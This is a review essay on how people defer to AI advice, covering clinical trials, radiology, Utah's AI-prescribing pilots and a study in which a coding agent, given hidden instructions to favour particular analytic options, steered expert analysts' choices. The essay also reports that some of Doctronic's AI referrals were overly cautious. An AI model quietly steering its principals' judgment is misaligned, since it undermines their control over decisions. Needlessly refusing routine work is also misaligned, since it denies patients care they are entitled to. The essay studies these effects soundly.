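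As in the earlier study, the AI improved the clinicians' notes. An expert panel was also more likely to rate their diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28% of cases, so the trial may understate what the tool could do if clinicians used it better.

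However, a study in Nigeria gives a reason to be careful with ratings based on notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had 21 health workers at two clinics examine 660 patients and write a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. An on-site doctor then examined and treated each patient, and later compared the two versions of the plan without being told which was which.

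The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, finding an error in 64% of the original plans and in about 63% of the revised ones. The AI made nearly four recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third. The ones they followed were only slightly more likely than randomly chosen ones to bring the plan closer to the doctor's, so the health workers did little to filter the advice.

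Academic doctors who saw only the records preferred the revised plans. This may be because a language model is good at making a record look complete, and someone who never met the patient can't tell what is missing. But the academics, who were more highly trained, may also have understood the long-term risks better. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with high blood pressure. The academics expected more benefit from the extra treatment the AI recommended for them, while the on-site doctors may have doubted that these patients would keep taking it.

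Penda's raters also saw only the notes, so some of the improvement they found may be in the notes and not in the care itself. But Penda's clinicians were treating their own patients, had months to get used to the tool and received coaching, while the Nigerian health workers knew that a doctor would make the real decisions.

### When the advice is wrong

Advice that helps on average can still do harm when it is wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

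Doctors given faulty advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases. Three of the cases had faulty advice, which implies an average loss of about 28 points on each of those three if the others were unaffected. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger.

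The trial compared doctors who got some faulty advice with doctors who got only correct advice. It had no group without AI advice, so it can't show how much of this gap is automation bias. A doctor who ignored a faulty recommendation and reasoned as well as she would have alone could still score lower than a colleague whom ChatGPT had helped. Half of the advice given to the affected group was wrong, which is far more than a doctor would expect from a current model. The result shows that even trained doctors do much worse when some of the advice is wrong than when all of it is correct, but not how often they would get wrong advice in practice.

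A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating from three other language models and a coloured light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

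Such warnings are cheap to produce and show the doctor where to look, unlike general advice to be sceptical. But the researchers had planted the errors, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. If ChatGPT misses a rare disease because textbooks describe it badly, models trained on the same textbooks may also miss it and show a green light.

Citations can mislead in a similar way. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors in their dermatology study to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer. When a doctor's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI's, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source supported it. The numbers are small, and doctors who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, checking that a source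 seems to agree with an answer is much easier than checking that the answer is right for the patient, and doctors may assume that they have done the second when they have only done the first.

### Combining a prediction with one's own view

The doctors in the faulty-advice trials appear to have trusted the AI too much, but a radiology experiment found mostly the opposite. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had professional radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's prediction and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, describes a dataset of 324 X-rays and 227 radiologists. In the largest part, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 with each of the four combinations of information.

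AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. According to the summary in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

Numbers make the second mistake easier to see. Suppose half of the patients like this one have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 75%, or odds of three to one. The AI also gives 75%. If the AI used independent evidence, she should multiply the odds to get nine to one, or 90%. If it responded to the same shadow, its agreement adds no new evidence, and she should stay at 75%. To know which is right, she has to know what the AI based its prediction on, which she can't learn from the percentage alone.

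Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could correct the first mistake but make the second one worse. A hospital could avoid both by assigning each scan to either the AI or the radiologist, as with the insurance clerk's routine and unusual claims. But it would then lose the benefit of using both when the radiologist knows something the AI doesn't, perhaps from the patient's history.

Doctors' responses to AI advice also change as they use it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year.

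The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard. The rejection rate is consistent with either explanation. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others rejected almost none. Unless their patients differed just as much, some of them must have relied on the software too much or too little. A hospital could learn more by occasionally having radiologists read a scan before they see the AI's result.

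### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

If doctors do stop looking as hard, they might also find less when the AI isn't there. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps, which are growths in the bowel. Their study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, was published in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology in August 2025. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced with those performed without it in the three months after, covering 1,443 patients in all.

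Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the examinations before the AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports a margin of error of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this six-point fall. An analysis that included the patients' age and sex also linked exposure to AI with lower detection. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

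By Di Santi and Florida's measure, this would be a drift of about minus two percentage points a month. But their measure assumes equally hard tests, and the study compared different patients. The study was also retrospective and observational, so nobody had randomly assigned doctors to use AI. Other changes at the centres around the same time, such as in staffing or in which patients were examined without AI, could have contributed to the fall. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would help rule this out.

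According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that detection fell more at centres that had started with higher rates. This is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. Chance alone could produce the pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three. But chance can't as easily explain why the average across all the centres fell.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Healthcare in Europe, called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. But according to Scientific American, the researchers' explanation is that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused". Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures, so I think the doctors' attention is more likely to have changed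 than their ability.

Patients would be worse off whether doctors had become less attentive or lost skill, but doctors could recover their attention much faster. The centres could find out which had happened by leaving the AI off for a few weeks and seeing how quickly detection recovered.

At Penda, by contrast, clinicians seem to have learned from the tool's alerts to avoid common mistakes. Korom and colleagues also recorded how often a clinician's first entry triggered a red alert, before she had seen any advice on it. In the group with the tool, this fell from 45% to 35% of visits during the study, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Some clinicians may just have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. A Penda clinician keeps practising because she has to make her own plan at every visit, whereas a doctor whose screen marks polyps as she looks for them gets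 less practice at finding them unprompted.

This comparison is inconclusive because the tasks are so different and Penda's clinicians still had the tool. Agweyu and colleagues didn't test the clinicians without it in their later trial either, but they warn that sustained reliance could erode skills.

### Whose values a recommendation contains

Even a doctor with perfect skill and perfect predictions would have to decide which outcomes matter most. Suppose, hypothetically, that a blood thinner lowers a patient's yearly risk of a stroke from 5% to 2% but adds a 2% yearly risk of a serious bleed. A patient who thinks the two are equally bad should take it, because it prevents three strokes for every two bleeds it causes, but a patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a stroke should refuse. An AI that recommends the drug to both gives the second patient the wrong advice, even though it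 predicted the risks correctly.

Goh and colleagues give a more realistic example in their management trial. A scan of a hospital patient happens to show a two-centimetre lung nodule with a high chance of being cancer. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone who is unlikely to return, and an outpatient scan for someone who wants to avoid an invasive procedure. For a patient with a short life expectancy, repeating the imaging from time to time may be enough. The probability of cancer could be the same in each case.

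A treatment recommendation has to favour some outcome, even if nobody mentions it. The sepsis system studied by Sivaraman and colleagues ranks treatments by the predicted risk of dying in hospital. Most patients would put survival first, but a frail patient might care more about being able to live at home afterwards, which the ranking does not account for. A doctor who follows the ranking adopts the developers' choice of outcome.

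Other people's values enter the advice in less obvious ways. Guidelines reflect their authors' views on which risks are worth taking, and often on what a health system can afford. An alert against an unnecessary antibiotic protects the patient from side effects and other people from resistant bacteria. When Penda relaxed its alerts on incomplete histories, it weighed thoroughness against its clinicians' time. These can all be good reasons, but they are not the patient's own, and she may want to know about them.

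Human doctors also impose their values on patients, and AI could reduce this problem. In the management trial, doctors using GPT-4 often considered the patient's circumstances. Goh and colleagues suspect this was partly because people had rated empathetic, patient-centred answers highly during the model's training. An AI reminder to ask what the patient wants is useful if the doctor then asks the patient instead of relying on the model's prediction.

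One remedy would be for the AI to predict the results of each treatment and leave the doctor and patient to choose. The sepsis experiment suggests that this could have drawbacks, since doctors who saw several options did no better than those without AI, and some found the conflicting suggestions frustrating. But the experiment scored decisions by what experts preferred, and it used cases on paper, so doctors could not ask the patients anything. Listing options may still be a good way to find out whether someone wants a biopsy, even if it is a poor way to find the treatment experts would choose in an emergency.

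A single recommendation could also include its aim, such as "lowest predicted risk of dying in hospital", so that the doctor could ask the patient whether she shares it. If a system prescribes without a doctor, it must ask the patient itself, or someone must settle the question in advance.

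## AI systems that prescribe in Utah

Utah lets AI systems prescribe drugs in two pilots, and it plans for doctors to stop approving each prescription as the pilots progress. Doctronic's system renews nearly 200 common medications. Nolla Health's system has issued new prescriptions for acne since October 2026.

Both pilots limit what the AI may choose, which partly settles whose aims count. Someone renewing a blood pressure drug has presumably already discussed its purpose with a doctor, so Doctronic's AI only has to decide whether the patient should continue. Nolla's AI chooses a treatment, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A mistaken renewal could still do more harm, because Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, while the wrong acne cream rarely does lasting harm.

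State law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax a rule for one product for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it needs the consent of the agency that regulates the industry, which for these pilots is the Division of Professional Licensing.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
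| What the AI may do | Renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days | Issue a first prescription |
| What it may not do | Start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances | Prescribe anything that isn't topical, or treat severe acne |
| Price to the patient | $4 per renewal | From $4.99 a month |
| Doctor approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
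| After that | Doctors review 5–10% each month | Doctors review a weekly sample |

### A patient's visit

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes Doctronic's procedure. Despite the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and searches a national prescription network for anything newer. If it finds a different dose, it refers her to a doctor.

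A chatbot then asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, the AI sends the renewal to her pharmacy. It must refer her to a doctor if the case is complex, the information conflicts or her condition suggests a complication from the drug. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI.

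The software checks the patient's identity and prescription against other evidence, but it relies on her for much of the other information it uses. If she doesn't know that she has a stomach ulcer, or doesn't think to mention it, the AI may renew her blood thinner. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered requiring access to the patient's health record, and compared the information available in the pilot with what doctors usually have when they renew a drug. The comparison is fair, because doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, later listed better access to records among the improvements to the pilot.

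According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, a Nolla patient gives her medical history and uploads photos of her face in different lighting. The AI maps her skin and recommends a treatment. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the AI also scores the severity of her acne, and that severe or complex cases go to a doctor. The patient then has weekly check-ins, and one of Nolla's clinicians takes over if the treatment isn't working.

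These check-ins are useful because the patient can see whether her skin is improving. Someone taking a cholesterol drug usually feels the same whether or not it is working, so asking her about it is much less informative.

### How doctors withdraw

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight for Nolla. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the AI issues prescriptions and physicians review them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. KSL instead reports that the second stage covers about 500 more patients after the first 100.

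In the first stage, a doctor can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. In the second, the patient may have started the treatment before the doctor finds the problem. Sampling leaves most prescriptions unread, so it is mainly useful for checking whether the system as a whole is working.

A doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may accept it without enough scrutiny, as arbitrators and radiologists might. The state would learn more from the first stage if some doctors decided before seeing the recommendation.

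Doctronic's 250 patients may also be too few. If they were spread evenly over 190 drugs, doctors would review only one or two renewals of each before the AI starts issuing them alone. Some drugs could have none. The agreement sets the number at 250 patients in total, although the law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes a much stricter rule of 250 reviewed renewals for each class of drug.

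The agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the company must demonstrate consistent safety before it moves on. Setting a pass mark in advance would make that requirement easier to enforce.

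### What a sample can detect

Suppose 1% of prescriptions are wrong, and that errors occur independently. The chance that $n$ cases contain at least one error is $1-0.99^n$:

| Cases a doctor reviews | Chance that they include an error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 63% |
| One sample of 20 | 18% |
| Ten samples of 20 | 87% |

A doctor who reviewed the first 100 cases would therefore miss the problem more than a third of the time, even if she recognised every error. Weekly samples of 20 would probably include an error within ten weeks. But if she recognises only 60% of errors, like the insurance clerk in the earlier cost model, her chance of finding one falls to 45% in the first 100 cases and 70% in the ten weekly samples.

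A clean record is also limited evidence of safety, because a system that gets 3% of prescriptions wrong would still get through 100 cases without an error about one time in twenty. A system with a 0.6% error rate would have the same chance of getting through 500 cases without an error. Such a record may be good enough for acne cream, but it would be less reassuring for a drug where a rare mistake can kill, because 500 cases have only a 5% chance of including an error that happens once in 10,000.

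If doctors review a random 5% of renewals, about 95% of the wrong ones go through without anyone reading them. Reviewing only a sample can still be sensible if errors are rare and mild, or if doctors would make as many themselves. Doctors could find more errors by also reviewing the cases most likely to be wrong, such as acne scored just below the threshold for referral. They would still need the random sample to estimate how often the AI is wrong overall.

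### Results from the first pilot

Doctronic's own doctors produced the results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the reviewing doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought 31% of these referrals were overly cautious.

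Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. Nine of the referrals were unnecessary. Of the 72 recommended renewals, the first doctor held back about six, and both doctors held back about two.

The 91% figure is more informative than the 97%, because only disputed renewals got a second review, which could raise the score but never lower it. If two doctors each objected to a random 9% of renewals, they would both object to the same one less than 1% of the time, so the AI would score over 99% after the second review. The second doctor actually shared the first one's doubts in about a third of the disputed cases, which suggests that many of those doubts had some basis.

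Utah told its medical board that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a reasonable standard for judgment calls, but the reviewers judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss the same problems it did. The state has begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would spare some patients an unnecessary referral, but the published agreement rate applies to the more cautious version. Doctors should separately review the renewals that the cautious version would not have approved before the company relies on that rate.

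The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. Doctors were still approving every renewal after seven months.

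Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent care visits, and the treatment plans matched 99.2% of the time. Officials told Medical Economics (2026) that this result helped inform their decision. But treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug they have taken for years. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

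Nolla's pilot is newer. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL that Nolla had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. The company must now send the state monthly reports.

### Objections from doctors

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it started. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical decision, because a patient may need a different dose, have developed side effects or be taking a new medication. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months.

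The Utah Department of Commerce refused, mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That review addressed the worry about immediate harm, but not the board's objection to letting an AI make the decision later. In a June letter, the American College of Physicians addressed the later phases, arguing that the AI's agreement with reviewing doctors does not by itself show that it is safe to use independently.

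The criticism has had some effect. Utah removed at least one drug from the list, and Perrone says it removed a treatment for irregular heartbeats. The AI office also set up a working group with the board. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that board members helped develop Nolla's pilot.

### Access and cost

Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI* reports that Doctronic's founders replied that "the status quo is the biggest risk". In their proposal, they noted that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. Co-founder Matt Pavelle blames 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States on people not taking their medication, and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions.

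That 30% is not a good estimate of what the AI could prevent, because Pavelle's examples of difficulty include both patients who have run out of renewals and patients who can't afford the drug. Doctronic can help the first group for $4, but a renewal doesn't help the second group.

The disagreement is largely about what would happen to patients without the AI. If a patient would otherwise see a doctor who notices her ulcer, replacing that visit could harm her. If she would otherwise run out of her blood thinner, a prompt renewal could prevent a stroke. If her doctor would have approved the request without reviewing it, she loses little. The share of patients in each situation matters more than how often the AI agrees with doctors, but nobody has measured that share. A good start would be to offer the service to randomly chosen patients and compare their missed doses and hospital admissions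 with those of patients who weren't offered it.

Nolla makes two arguments for its service. Its chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the service helps people who would otherwise wait a long time or go without care. Fadul says it frees dermatologists to treat melanoma. Both can be true, but the second doesn't apply to patients who would have gone without care, because they weren't taking up a dermatologist's time. The first also assumes that these patients need treatment, which they can judge better for acne than for most conditions.

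### Who is liable

Normally, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Under Doctronic's agreement, however, a doctor can be the named prescriber for renewals she had no part in, and the licensing division will not discipline her for that alone. This is an unusually clear case of formal authority without real authority.

An injured patient can still sue Doctronic. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (Marketplace, 2026) that courts have not yet worked out whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI, so a patient who wins is more likely to be paid. It must also keep a log of the AI's decisions, which could help the patient show what went wrong.

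Nolla's later contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), bars the company's terms of service from limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Without this rule, a patient could give up the right to sue that the state's agreement preserves just by clicking "accept". The state has also had Doctronic's terms changed to clarify liability.

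### Proposals that go further

Utah has approved a third company, Legion Health, to renew a narrower range of psychiatric drugs, and has asked its medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals. Fadul hopes to offer Nolla's service to patients as young as 13, and the company is considering adding birth control.

Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, according to Perrone. Bills in Iowa and Idaho go further and propose formal licences for AI medical services. Many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI and says much of the resistance to it comes from health workers' economic fears. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber under federal drug law if the Food and Drug Administration has authorised it and the state allows it to prescribe.

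Doctronic treats its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts believe it is also a medical device that needs federal permission. The company's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had asked for that permission. The Food and Drug Administration says it has not authorised any AI chatbots.

One of the long-term options in Utah's slides is to license an AI much as the state licenses a physician, with federally evaluated training, a supervised "digital residency" and continuing enforcement. The comparison is imperfect because a company can change its AI overnight and use the new version for every patient at once, whereas a doctor keeps her habits after residency and treats a limited number of patients. The licence would therefore need to cover a particular version, and after a substantial change doctors should again have to approve each prescription.

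## Expert analysts and an agent with a preference

A doctor who reviews one of Utah's AI renewals can sometimes tell that it was wrong, but a judgment call often has no wrong option. As agents do more of the coding and calculation in expert work, judgment calls make up a growing share of the work left for people. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the important decisions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested that assumption in a randomised trial.

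They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics used to work out whether one thing causes another. Each acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for farms that chose to join. The analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4% before extending the service, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

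The analysts worked for about an hour with the coding agent Claude Code. On the way to a recommendation they had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the full set:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost |
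| How to compare farms | Adjust for known differences between them | Compare how they changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| How to weight farms | Each farm equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

The choice of comparison is typical. Farms volunteered for the service, so the ones that joined may already have been better run. An analyst can adjust for differences that the cooperative recorded, such as size, but not for a farmer's skill. Comparing changes over time removes any difference that stays constant, but it gives the wrong answer if the farms that joined were already improving faster. The analyst has to decide which problem is likely to be worse.

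For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, no participant suspected that someone had assigned the agent's views.

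### Yield per hectare or per dollar

An invented example shows how much one of these decisions can matter. Suppose a typical farm harvests 5.0 tonnes per hectare and spends $1,000 per hectare. After a year of advice, it harvests 5.3 tonnes and spends $1,050. Its yield per hectare has risen by 6%, comfortably above the board's threshold, but its yield per dollar has risen by only about 1%, well below it.

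An agent that favours the first measure could point out that the farms can't easily get more land, so the cooperative should care about what each hectare produces. An agent that favours the second could reply that any farm can raise yields by buying more fertiliser, without becoming more productive. Both arguments are sound. Which matters more depends on whether land or money limits these farmers, and on whether the cooperative exists to grow more food or to make its members better off. An analyst who hears only the first argument will probably recommend expanding the service, and one who hears only the second will probably recommend ending it, though neither will have made a mistake.

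### How often the coin decided

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Herdağdelen and colleagues also found that participants chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

The second figure is more useful because it indicates how often people would have followed the agent whichever option it suggested. Anyone who always picks yield per hectare adds nothing to the difference, and anyone who does the opposite of what the agent suggests reduces it, so at least 72% of the decisions were deferrals. If nobody did the opposite, people made the other 28% regardless of the agent and agreed with it half the time by chance, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86%.

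The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller. Participants were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy when their agent favoured it. A difference this large would appear about 7% of the time if the agent's preference had no direct effect (p = 0.069), so it is not significant by the usual 5% standard. Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could get people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. That effect was 23 points, which was also not significant (p = 0.11).

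The recommendations can't be treated as the analysts' own. Knowing only which way the agent leaned on the four analytical decisions, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common one. The farm example suggests why. Once an analyst has chosen a measure, a comparison, a set of farms and a weighting, she has an estimate, and the board's threshold largely determines what she should recommend. An agent that has influenced the estimate can therefore affect the recommendation with little need to argue for it.

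The 82% figure comes from an exploratory analysis, though, so the analysis needs repeating with new participants. Four coin flips have 16 possible results, which leaves only about three people per result. A prediction rule fitted to so few people can seem more accurate than it is.

### Persuasion or deference

Perhaps the participants weighed the agent's arguments and found them convincing. Experts are supposed to change their minds when they hear a good argument, and the agent was honest.

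But the arguments they heard depended on a coin flip. If people are convinced by whichever case they hear, whether for yield per hectare or yield per dollar, their agreement is weak evidence of which measure suits the cooperative. The participants could have asked about alternatives, but according to KIberblick, they neither did so nor took a position in 39% of decisions. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it. KIberblick attributes the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option".

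A second possibility is that the participants didn't care. Someone choosing between two equally good hotels loses nothing by accepting the first suggestion, and an analyst who considers two methods equally sound might reasonably do the same. Indifference probably explains some of the result. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position, and many participants probably had no view by then. Indifference explains less about the participants who had already taken a side, since indifferent people would have had no reason to take one. When the agent disagreed with these participants, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. However, some of them may have held their first view only weakly, and the comparison rests on relatively few decisions because the agent had usually spoken first.

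The participants' explanations are harder to interpret. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. KIberblick's headline, that experts follow the agent without noticing, goes further than the data. People usually justify a choice by giving reasons without saying where they got them, just as an analyst might use an argument from a textbook without citing it. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately, and only 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

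People also had poor insight into what influenced their decisions long before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price influenced their valuations as much as it influenced students' valuations. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgment. If experts cannot reliably report how much a listed price influenced them, asking analysts how much they relied on an AI agent is unlikely to measure deferral well.

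### How much weight the trial can bear

The trial had only 50 participants, but they made about 200 analytical decisions between them, and a 72-point effect can be detected in a small sample. IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. However, a trial this small could easily have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans, and nearly a third of the participants had at most two years of experience in analysis.

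Registering a plan in advance is a standard safeguard against choosing an analysis that happens to give a striking result, but the researchers registered theirs after 17 of the participants had begun. The late registration matters little for the main finding, because no reasonable choice of method would reduce 72 points to zero, but it matters more for the effect on the recommendation, which was close to the threshold for significance.

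The cooperative was fictional and its data were synthetic, so nobody would lose a subsidy because of a careless choice. The participants knew a lot about statistics but little about farming. A real analyst who expects questions from a board might push back more, and one who has worked with the cooperative for years would already know whether its members are short of land or money. But she might also have many other reports to finish, so deferral could be either higher or lower in real work.

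The main limitation of the result is that the researchers instructed the agent to take a side. An ordinary agent might present both options or express its preference less firmly. The 86% therefore measures what a one-sided agent can do with experts, and the figure for everyday use could be much lower. Ordinary agents do have preferences, however. When the researchers ran an agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

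### Fewer flaws with the agent

The agent also seems to have made the analyses better. According to IT之家, 55% of analyses made without the agent had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those made with it. The median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes.

Coin flips decided which options an agent favoured, not who had an agent. All 50 participants in the trial had one, and IT之家 mentions no random assignment between them and the people who worked without one. Those people may therefore have been less skilled or less motivated, or may have worked under different conditions. The 49-point gap is too large to dismiss, but the true benefit could be considerably smaller.

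If even half of the reduction in serious errors is real, telling analysts to work alone would be a poor response to the trial. They would regain control of the judgment calls that the agent now influences, but they would make several times as many serious errors.

### When the advice can be wrong

Most research on deferral uses questions with right answers, so researchers can count the errors people adopt. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments included 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 25 points when the AI was correct and fell by 15 when it was faulty.

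These figures make relying on the AI look fairly sensible. If the two effects stayed the same whatever the AI's overall reliability, having it would improve a person's average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time, the point where the gains and losses cancel out. The concern is the individual cases where the AI is wrong, because people rejected only about 20% of its faulty answers. When Shaw and Nave paid them for accuracy and told them whether they had been right, this rose to 42%, so they still accepted more than half of the faulty answers.

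Bad advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because these rarely appear in the text that language models learn from. The model they used almost always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

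In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with prepared wrong answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%. A later experiment also measured confidence. When no money was at stake, people who could use the AI reported an average confidence of 76 out of 100 and were right 10% of the time, while those who couldn't reported 30 and were right 28% of the time.

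The researchers then offered ten cents for a correct answer and took away ten cents for a wrong one, with no penalty for declining. Under these terms, answering is worthwhile only if you think you are more likely to be right than wrong. People with AI reported a confidence of about 74, so if we read that as a probability, they were right to answer given what they believed. Their mistake was believing the AI, which is understandable because people usually get correct answers from AI and the researchers had deliberately chosen questions where it would fail. Newer models answered many of the same questions correctly.

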